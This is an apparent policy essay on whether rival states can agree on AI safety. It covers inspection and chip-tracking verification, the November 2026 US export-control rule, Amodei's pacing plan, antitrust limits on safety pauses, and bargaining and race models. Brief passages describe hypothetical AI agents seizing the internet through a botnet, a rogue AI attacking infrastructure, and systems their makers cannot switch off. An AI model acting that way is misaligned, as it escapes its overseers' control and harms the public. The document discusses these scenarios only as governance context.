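Inspectors could tell each country whether the other was keeping its word, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections also create a security risk. An inspection that reveals enough to catch a cheat could also reveal information that helps an enemy. For example, a team that visits a base to look for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. If distrust were the only obstacle to arms control, states could open their bases and laboratories to inspectors, and they would have many more agreements than they do.

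Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. An arms deal is worth more to the two of them than an arms race, and the first state loses its share of that benefit if it is caught cheating. Suppose that a secret weapons programme costs 1 in each period and has a 10% chance of succeeding in that period, which would bring a gain of 40. The expected gain from cheating is then 10% of 40, minus the cost of 1, or 3. Suppose also that the deal is worth 10 to the first state. It loses that 10 if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapon, or if the other side detects the work before then. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detecting an unfinished programme is above about 22%, which a state might manage with spies and satellites.

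If the gain is 400, as it might be for a technology that could decide the balance of power, the temptation is 39, while the cheat can lose at most 10 even if detection is certain. Inspecting five times as often would cut the programme's chance of succeeding between visits to 2%, and the deal could then hold if each visit had about a 78% chance of exposing the programme. But inspectors who come that often and search that thoroughly will also learn a great deal about other things. If what they learn gives their own government a big enough military advantage, that government will break the deal. For some technologies, no level of inspection is both strict enough to catch cheats and harmless enough to accept.

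Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods of rivalry that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them because they would have exposed British military weaknesses. Limits on battleships worked better because spies could count the ships. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly confined their agreements to weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

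AI might be an especially bad case for an agreement. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies, looking at how easily an outsider can tell each one's military uses from its civilian uses and how widely armies and economies use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

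| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles: agreements with many ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: agreements checked by spying or limited inspection |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons, modern drones: almost no agreements |

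Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are one example. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a full ban, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites, and that inspections could reveal too much about American forces. Yet three years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because only the inner workings of a system might show what it was for, and states will hesitate to reveal algorithms that they also use in other weapons and products.

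This forecast is based on other technologies, and it applies best to agreements that ban military uses of AI but allow civilian ones. A minimum safety standard could apply to every powerful model, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model was military. But they would still have to inspect laboratories whose work is used in much of the economy and perhaps by the armed forces. They would also learn how far along each rival was, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that such information can affect how dangerous a race is.

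Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how other states use AI than what AI they own. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals, for example, could be monitored without access to anyone's software, because the damage would be visible. They admit that nobody could respond until the damage had occurred. That delay may be tolerable for an attack on a hospital's computers, but responding afterwards is little use against a system that its makers can't switch off.

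### What inspectors could check in an AI agreement

Most plans for verifying AI agreements, like Brundage's suggestion, begin with chips and data centres. The main methods are tracking where chips are, counting how much computing they do, and inspecting what they are doing. Each successive method reveals more of what a rival wants to know, but also more of what a developer wants to hide.

One way to track chips is to time their replies. A server at a known address sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer correctly. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A slow reply proves much less, because a bad connection could also explain it. The method also fails if someone has copied the chip's secret code,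 and it can't find a chip that was never registered.

The need for a chip register is a reason to start early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the world powers began tracking all AI chips immediately. Every year without a register adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. This is a better reason for early agreement than most that supporters give, because delay clearly makes the task harder. Rivals could start counting chips years before they agreed on any limits.

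An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can work out, mostly by multiplication, how much computation its owner could have done. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second perform 10^19 a second together. If an agreement capped training runs at 10^25 operations, that data centre could reach the cap in under 12 days. But to find out whether the chips trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions, the inspector needs records from inside the data centre, which brings back the problem of secrets.

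A cap on computation also weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes that member states restrict some research as well, including research that could undermine verification. Inspectors would treat any novel AI methods they found in use as evidence of forbidden work. The proposal exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but it would still go far beyond a minimum safety standard. As the paper acknowledges, methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones, and a state can simply announce that it is leaving the agreement.

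These methods are proposals. Location checks rely on long-established physics and computing caps on simple arithmetic, but that doesn't show that either would work against a government that owns the building, controls the staff and wants to cheat. Even people who design verification don't always picture states agreeing early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several scenarios, including one in which countries restrict the size of training runs after a rogue AI has attacked critical infrastructure and caused hundreds of deaths.

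Verifying a minimum safety standard would require different evidence from verifying a cap. Inspectors would have to know that a developer had run the agreed tests on the model it was actually using. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests on publicly sold models without entering a data centre. Models that a company or a government keeps for its own use are much harder to check, and may well include the most capable ones. Counting chips could at least limit how many such models anyone could train unseen.

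### Buying restraint with technology

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a bargain in which the laggard in a technology race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, because each side would lose something by breaking it. Sceptics usually assume instead that a rival gets only the other side's promise in return for its restraint.

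Money wouldn't work as well. If the leader paid in one go, the laggard could take the money and keep racing, and no court could make a state pay it back. If the leader paid in yearly instalments, its reason to keep paying would weaken each year, because the laggard would have stopped its research and would be falling further behind. Once the laggard could no longer catch up, the leader could safely stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the offer.

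Sharing technology keeps the laggard close behind the leader. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can go back to racing with most of what it needs. The leader knows this threat remains, so its promise to share is believable.

The bargain can also survive imperfect monitoring. Suppose a laggard expects the technology it will receive to be worth 20, and could gain 6 by secretly resuming the forbidden work. If discovery would end the sharing, the laggard loses more than it gains, on average, by cheating once the chance of discovery is above 30%, so inspectors can miss most violations and still deter them. Under an agreement that only promises restraint, a cheat has no shared technology to lose, so the inspectors need to be better.

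When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is very far ahead has little to fear and no reason to share anything. But if the laggard is very close behind, it has a good chance of winning, and the leader would have to give away most of its advantage to persuade it not to race.

This makes sharing a poor fit for an agreement that rivals sign before anyone knows who will lead, and therefore who should share and who should stop. Sharing also differs from healthy competition, because one side stops competing in part of the field. A government that hopes to win may see that as a humiliation as well as a loss.

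### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

*The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes and helps states use nuclear technology peacefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and could get help with nuclear power in return.

The treaty had a serious verification problem because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. A senior American official noted in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear facility on their own but usually couldn't know what went on inside without inspecting it. So the treaty let states produce bomb material as long as the agency could check what they did with it.

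Vaynman and Volpe argue that states let the inspectors in because nuclear technology had few uses, so a visit to a reactor revealed little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspections to steal civil nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

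In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries could soon have nuclear weapons. Only nine have them today, but it's hard to say how much sharing technology helped keep the number low. Some historians give more credit to the superpowers, which wanted to keep the bomb to themselves and pressured weaker states to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American promises to defend allies also gave several countries less reason to want their own bomb.

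Nuclear assistance may also have done harm. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a "robust debate" over whether the system built around the agency has done more harm than good. The critics' worry dates back to at least 1957, when the CIA judged that a country with a fairly large civil nuclear programme would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme. The help that persuades a country to give up nuclear weapons can therefore also make it easier for that country to build them.

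With AI, that problem could be worse. A country with a civil reactor still has to make bomb material and build a weapon, which takes time and gives inspectors something to look for. A general-purpose AI model that helps chemists design medicines may need very little change before it helps them design poisons. Safety techniques are less dangerous to share, but a rival that is behind might not value them enough to give up a chance of winning. The knowledge that would do most to persuade a rival to hold back would probably also help it most if it cheated.

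Computing power could be better to trade. A leader could supply a laggard with advanced chips for data centres that inspectors visit, and cut off the supply if the laggard cheated. The laggard would keep the chips it already had, so its threat to resume racing would remain partly credible. The United States is doing nearly the opposite, using export controls on chips to try to keep China behind.

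## The case for waiting, or for leaving competition alone

Keeping advanced chips from China doesn't rule out an agreement with it. Some supporters of export controls think the United States should secure its lead first, because a country that is safely ahead has time to be careful and has more leverage in negotiations. Others would wait because they think nobody yet knows enough about AI to write good rules for it. The Trump administration opposes international rules altogether because it expects them to stifle the technology.

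### A lead first, then negotiations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks for both slower progress and a lasting American lead. He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

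Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has committed to do this whatever its rivals decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps needn't come strictly in this order, so he isn't asking Washington to win the race before it talks to Beijing. But he promises that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he also accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

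Export controls could let American companies slow down without losing their lead. The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Suppose both countries now advance at the same speed, and measure the lead in months of progress at that speed. If American companies slowed down by a quarter to take more care and Chinese companies didn't, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear in a little over two years. If export controls also slowed Chinese companies by a quarter, the lead would stay the same. If the controls slowed them by 40%, the lead would grow by almost two months a year.

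These rates are invented, but Amodei hopes for something like the last case. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he wants: limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and curbs on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his belief that together these could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

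Another argument for keeping a lead is that the leaders in AI can shape the norms that govern it. Anthropic makes this argument in a policy paper on where the United States and China may stand in 2028, and concludes that democracies must lead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, Amodei wrote that export controls serve to keep democratic nations at the forefront, and that American companies would still have to build better models.

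All this assumes that a government with a lead will give up some of it to be more careful. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and his former AI adviser David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, thinks that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. If every month counts, a government will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

### The chip rule of November 2026

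80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which makes chips an obvious place to apply pressure. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But those rules mostly covered physical chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't import 5,000 of them could still rent as many in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet.

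On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, released a rule meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by giving a Chinese customer 200 chips in each of four connected buildings.

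The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. They also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees an unusually high risk that somebody will pass the chips on.

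The US government will decide on licences for data centres case by case, so it could in principle use them to bargain, for instance by approving more chips for Chinese companies that admit outside safety inspectors. In its announcement, BIS (2026) mentions no such exchange and presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions. Amodei (2026) doesn't propose trading the controls away either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Controls that Washington will never relax may slow China down, but they give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement.

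### How it looks to the rival

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump addressed President Xi Jinping's summit in Shenzhen. If the United States had offered China mutual restraint that week, the Chinese government would have had good reason to wonder whether Washington wanted safety or just an easier way to win the race.

Chinese commentators had already made this complaint about Amodei's essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst quoted by Sputnik from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. Both outlets belong to governments that oppose American controls, but the tension is plain in Amodei's own words. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to *The Straits Times*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave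 danger". He thinks the export controls may be sound, but would rather start from what both sides stand to lose.

Some of the people who build the models are distrustful too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a September post that other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped working, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu wants everyone to have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

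A formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute supports the same reply. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes it as a two-player race in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is cut. The column adds that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing.

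Controls can also strain relations with friendly countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that earlier American rules forced Japan and the Netherlands into the contest. The November rule will immediately disrupt business for chip designers in Israel that don't already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

None of this proves that the controls have kept the United States from reaching an agreement. The evidence is mostly commentary, and the two governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents despite their dispute over chips. The bigger difficulty is that if the controls work, the lead that was supposed to make negotiation possible could leave Washington unwilling to negotiate. As *The IAEA Solution* pointed out, a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share anything with the laggard.

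### Learn first, then regulate

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, whole industries depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early agreement emphasize how hard it is to make changes late, while people who would rather wait emphasize how little is known at the start, which in AI means not knowing what the technology can do.

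Amodei used to think it was too early to slow down AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he still thinks this made little sense at the time, because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now expects an extra year or two to be very valuable, because he sees today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

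This is a good argument against a pause in 2023, but it doesn't apply to everything rivals could have agreed on then. They could have set up a way to report incidents, or given outside evaluators access to their laboratories, without knowing what the evaluators would find.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed it. This is weak evidence for waiting. The government dropped the Diffusion Rule because a new administration had other ideas, and four months was hardly enough time for the technology to have overtaken it.

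The older limits on shipping chips fit Collingridge's dilemma better. Officials wrote them for physical goods, and then fast growth in cloud computing made it easier for Chinese companies to use the same chips remotely. By the time the government acted, operators were already serving such companies, and those operators now have 90 days to get a licence.

Collingridge himself advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. The November rule has some of this flexibility. It took effect at once as an "interim final" rule, but the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can add more countries. A safety standard could be similarly flexible if it required developers to run whatever tests a technical panel had approved that year, instead of a list fixed for ten years.

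Such standards are much easier to revise within one country. The United States can rewrite its export rules whenever it likes, but a treaty usually changes only if its members agree. A member that benefits from an outdated clause can refuse. An early international agreement would therefore do better to establish who updates the standard, and how, than to set the numbers.

Even a flexible rule can fall behind the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, while AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In November 2026 he concluded that the time for learning before regulating was over and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development of frontier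 AI.

### Let competition work

Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and won't allow it. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it has "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. His reason, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), was that AI is already bringing prosperity around the world and he didn't want to destroy its potential. Xi has taken the opposite line, saying in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

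Sacks has made the argument in more detail. He fears that an AI regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, with models waiting for approval while the United States falls behind China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". He also thinks that AI is "too powerful to centralize". Fortune (2026) reports his remarks and counters them with computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic. It acknowledges that this has become less true since California passed a law on frontier AI.

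The objection that rules would handicap American companies against China applies only to purely American rules, since an international standard would bind Chinese companies too if Beijing kept to it. The handicap might be small in any case. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. That is one blogger's rough figure, and it doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown like the one Amodei wants. Rules may also hold back useful innovation, and some economic models try to weigh that loss against the harm the rules prevent.

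Sacks's worry about centralised power is harder to answer, and Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, shares it from the opposite side of the race. Competition spreads a technology among many companies and lowers its price, whereas a few leading developers who agreed on how fast to go would control something everyone else needs.

### Could going faster be safer?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when no state can tell how far its rivals have got. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis made famous. When a state builds something to protect itself, its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is for defence or attack. They assume the worst and build their own, and one of them may decide to strike before it falls further behind. According to Kreps, this kind of uncertainty led the United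 States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

Fast and visible progress would shorten that dangerous period. AGI could then help to prevent wars, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis before they acted. For example, they might use it to predict how a blockade would affect the other side's politics, or how likely a small clash was to spread. Kreps suggests that governments and companies build their own systems, rather than share a single one run by the United Nations, and agree on common ways of testing them. Rivals would then at least have similar expectations about what a given move would lead to.

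Whether speed helps depends on how it changes the yearly risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the uncertain period will last 20 years, with a 2% chance of a major crisis each year. The chance of at least one crisis is then about 33%. Halving the period to ten years lowers it to about 18%. But if the rush raises the yearly risk to 5%, the chance over ten years is about 40%, higher than if the period had lasted the full 20 years at 2%. In this example, even doubling the yearly risk to 4% would cancel the benefit of halving the time.

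Kreps's Cold War example also raises a doubt about her conclusion. The crises she lists happened after the atomic bomb was built, so a new weapon can leave rivals uncertain about each other for many years. AGI might do the same, especially since software is easier to copy and hide than missiles.

She also assumes that governments and competing companies can see roughly how capable each other's systems are, from published test results or the amount of computing power they use. She admits that a state that reveals this information while its rival hides it could be at a disadvantage, and calls the problem a genuine prisoner's dilemma. She suggests tracking computing power and auditing hardware to make openness safer. Rivals would have to agree to most of this, so her argument for speed also supports early coordination on information and does not support racing in secret.

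### Safety pacts and cartels

Trump has asked when an industry's leaders ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer is the economist George Stigler's view, cited in The New Indian Express, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a safety standard costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for a newcomer that brings in $100 million. A standard that applied only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers, but it would still burden those that got close to the frontier. It might also burden Chinese developers, since the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

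Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same volume as Kreps, defend a degree of exclusion. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for instance with special hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies would join to win government business and keep access to valuable markets. The cartel depends on the threat of being shut out, which is also what a newcomer has most reason to fear.

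American competition law already restricts what companies can promise each other. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal whatever their purpose. A pact to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

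He tests the problem on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Who decides on a pause | Legal risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
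| Each company, for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Intermediate | One company's failed test still limits what another can sell |
| The companies, in a formal pact | High | A court may condemn it without hearing the reasons |
| Congress, by law | Low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | No such law seems close |

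The features that would make a pact effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also prove in court that it existed. Even if a court agreed to weigh the pact's benefits, safety might not count as one. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the law. Felstead thinks AI's dangers might persuade a court to be more lenient, since they could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But companies that lost could have to pay triple damages, so their lawyers may advise them not to risk a pact.

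Amodei wants the government to waive competition law so that companies in democratic countries can agree on limits. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He only wants competition authorities to say in their guidelines when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause.

Pauses fare worst under Felstead's analysis. A company that lets in outside evaluators without asking its rivals to do the same has made no agreement with those rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models but each remains free to release what it likes, neither company's output is limited, so on Felstead's reasoning this should be much safer than an agreement to pause. The risk would rise if they also promised to hold back any model that failed, but a minimum safety standard would have no force without such a promise.

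## Is agreement easier before anyone knows who is ahead?

The same safety agreement can set one rival back far more than another. If every developer must wait for outside testers, the leader loses some of its head start, while a developer half a year behind loses very little. Supporters of early agreement expect such terms to be easier to settle while nobody knows who will be ahead. Bargaining theory offers some support for this view, but also a reason to expect the opposite.

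### Fair rules behind a veil

Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why states set up common rules for some cross-border problems but fail to for others that look similar. Part of his answer is that negotiators often can't predict how a rule will affect them. A state that could end up on either side of a rule has good reason to want one that treats both sides fairly.

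Young's later article, *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), calls this the "veil of uncertainty" and distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls imagined people choosing rules without knowing their own place in society. Governments know their place, including how many chips they have, but are unsure how a particular arrangement will affect their interests over time.

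Suppose the United States and China are considering a rule that requires long safety tests. The rule makes both countries safer, which is worth 5 to each. It costs whichever country is leading 6, because the tests use up its head start, and it costs the laggard 2. Once everyone knows who leads, the leader would lose 1 on balance and refuses to sign. But a country that gives itself an even chance of leading expects to gain 1, the average of losing 1 and gaining 3, so it signs. (All these numbers are invented.)

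Whether a country signs depends on how likely it thinks it is to lead. A country that puts its chance of leading above 75% expects to be worse off if it signs. If both governments are 80% sure of winning, neither will sign, even though they can't both be right. A president as confident as Trump that his country is ahead may not think he is behind a veil of ignorance.

Young's argument was about natural resources and the environment, and he called his use of the evidence preliminary. An AI agreement might decide which country will be the most powerful in the world, which a fishing agreement rarely does. It would then also have to survive countries finding out who is ahead. In the example, the leading country would gain 1 by walking away at that point. Uncertainty also raises Collingridge's dilemma again, because negotiators who don't know whom a rule will favour may not know whether it will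 work either.

### Holding out for better terms

A long future can help sustain an agreement, as the repeated games showed. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that a long future also gives states more reason to fight over the terms. States can nearly always write a treaty in several ways, and they have to choose one before they can start keeping it.

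His model therefore has two phases. Two states begin with two possible deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both pay for the delay. Once one gives in, they carry out the chosen deal as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can still cheat. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

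gap ÷ [discount rate × (1 + combined cost of having no deal − gap)]

The gap is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other one. The discount rate is how much less a state values a benefit for each year it has to wait, so a state that cares a lot about the future has a low rate. In Fearon's illustration, the gap is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and the discount rate is 10%, which makes the average wait one year. The other rows below change one number at a time.

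| Case | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Fearon's illustration | 1 year |
| Both states care more about the future (discount rate of 5%) | 2 years |
| Having no deal costs each state 10 a year | 6 months |
| The gap between the deals is 0.2 | About 10 weeks |

Halving the discount rate doubles the wait, because good terms are worth more to a state that expects to live with them for a long time and cares about the future. Similarly, Fearon finds that when the gains from cooperating will last only for a fixed period, states agree sooner if that period is shorter. For example, central banks that want to prop up a currency for a few months have little reason to spend a year negotiating who pays.

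Supporters of early agreement also argue that early norms persist, which makes it harder for them to claim that rivals will care little about what the first rules contain. If governments believe that the first rules for AI will shape the next thirty years, they have strong reason to fight over them.

Uncertainty can also cause delay. In another version of the model, each state knows how much it suffers without a deal but not how much its rival does. A state that suffers little holds out to prove it. Suppose that a state loses between 1 and 2 a year without a deal, and that the discount rate is again 10%. A state that loses 2 a year gives in immediately. One that loses 1.5 is willing to hold out for about four years, and one that loses 1.2 for about eleven.

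Young describes states' uncertainty about their own future, which makes fair terms attractive to them. But a state that doesn't know how badly the other side needs a deal has a reason to wait. Governments are likely to face both kinds of uncertainty in the early years of a technology.

The ease of signing can also mislead. Fearon argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce. They may skip negotiations, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or sign something vague for political reasons. If many governments readily sign a declaration on AI, it could be because uncertainty made them fair-minded or because none of them expected to have to do anything.

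Fearon cites several studies of negotiations in which governments worried more about who would back down than about who would cheat. But as he notes, such studies mostly cover negotiations that took place. Governments that seriously feared cheating may never have started negotiating. His model also allows only two deals. States that can offer compromises between the two may settle sooner, though he concedes that bargaining theory doesn't clearly show how much sooner.

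### Which terms are still early

The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Suppose each state in Fearon's illustration is only 60% sure that its preferred deal will turn out to favour it. It then expects 0.6 from that deal and 0.4 from the other, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.2. As the table shows, the average wait drops from a year to about ten weeks. The veil makes states less confident about which terms will help them, so they hold out for less time.

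Agreement on AI should therefore be easiest on subjects where negotiators can't tell whom the terms favour. Computing power is a hard subject. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much of it as China, so the United States would lose far more from an equal cap on what each country may own. If both countries instead froze their present amounts, China would be held to a sixteenth of what the United States has. Any official can work this out, so it's already late to negotiate over computing power as if nobody knew who was ahead.

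It is harder to tell who would gain from a common format for reporting AI accidents, or from a procedure for choosing next year's safety tests, so an agreement on either would still be early. Such agreements are also less ambitious, and one on how to choose tests does little until someone is required to pass them.

Short, renewable agreements would also lower the stakes. A government will accept an unwelcome clause more readily for two years than for thirty. But each renewal lets a state that has pulled ahead demand better terms. A fixed end date also brings back the last-round problem, though Fearon gives it little weight.

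If a government uses an early advantage to get a very favourable AI treaty, its rival may not comply. In Fearon's model, lopsided deals between two equally powerful states are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

### A race in which ignorance is safer

What rivals know about each other also affects how careful they are when they have no agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) examines this with a model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

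1. Each team gets a capability c (skill, in this model, and no longer a cost) at random from between 0 and µ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to differ a lot, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

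Armstrong and colleagues then work out how much safety the teams choose when no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The level of safety depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount t raises its chance of winning by t/µ. Winning is worth e × s more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is t × e × s/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by t, so the expected loss is t/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If µ/(e × n) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

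If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks and stronger ones can take more care. With two teams, the stronger always wins, and each chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where c is the team's capability and e is the enmity between the teams.

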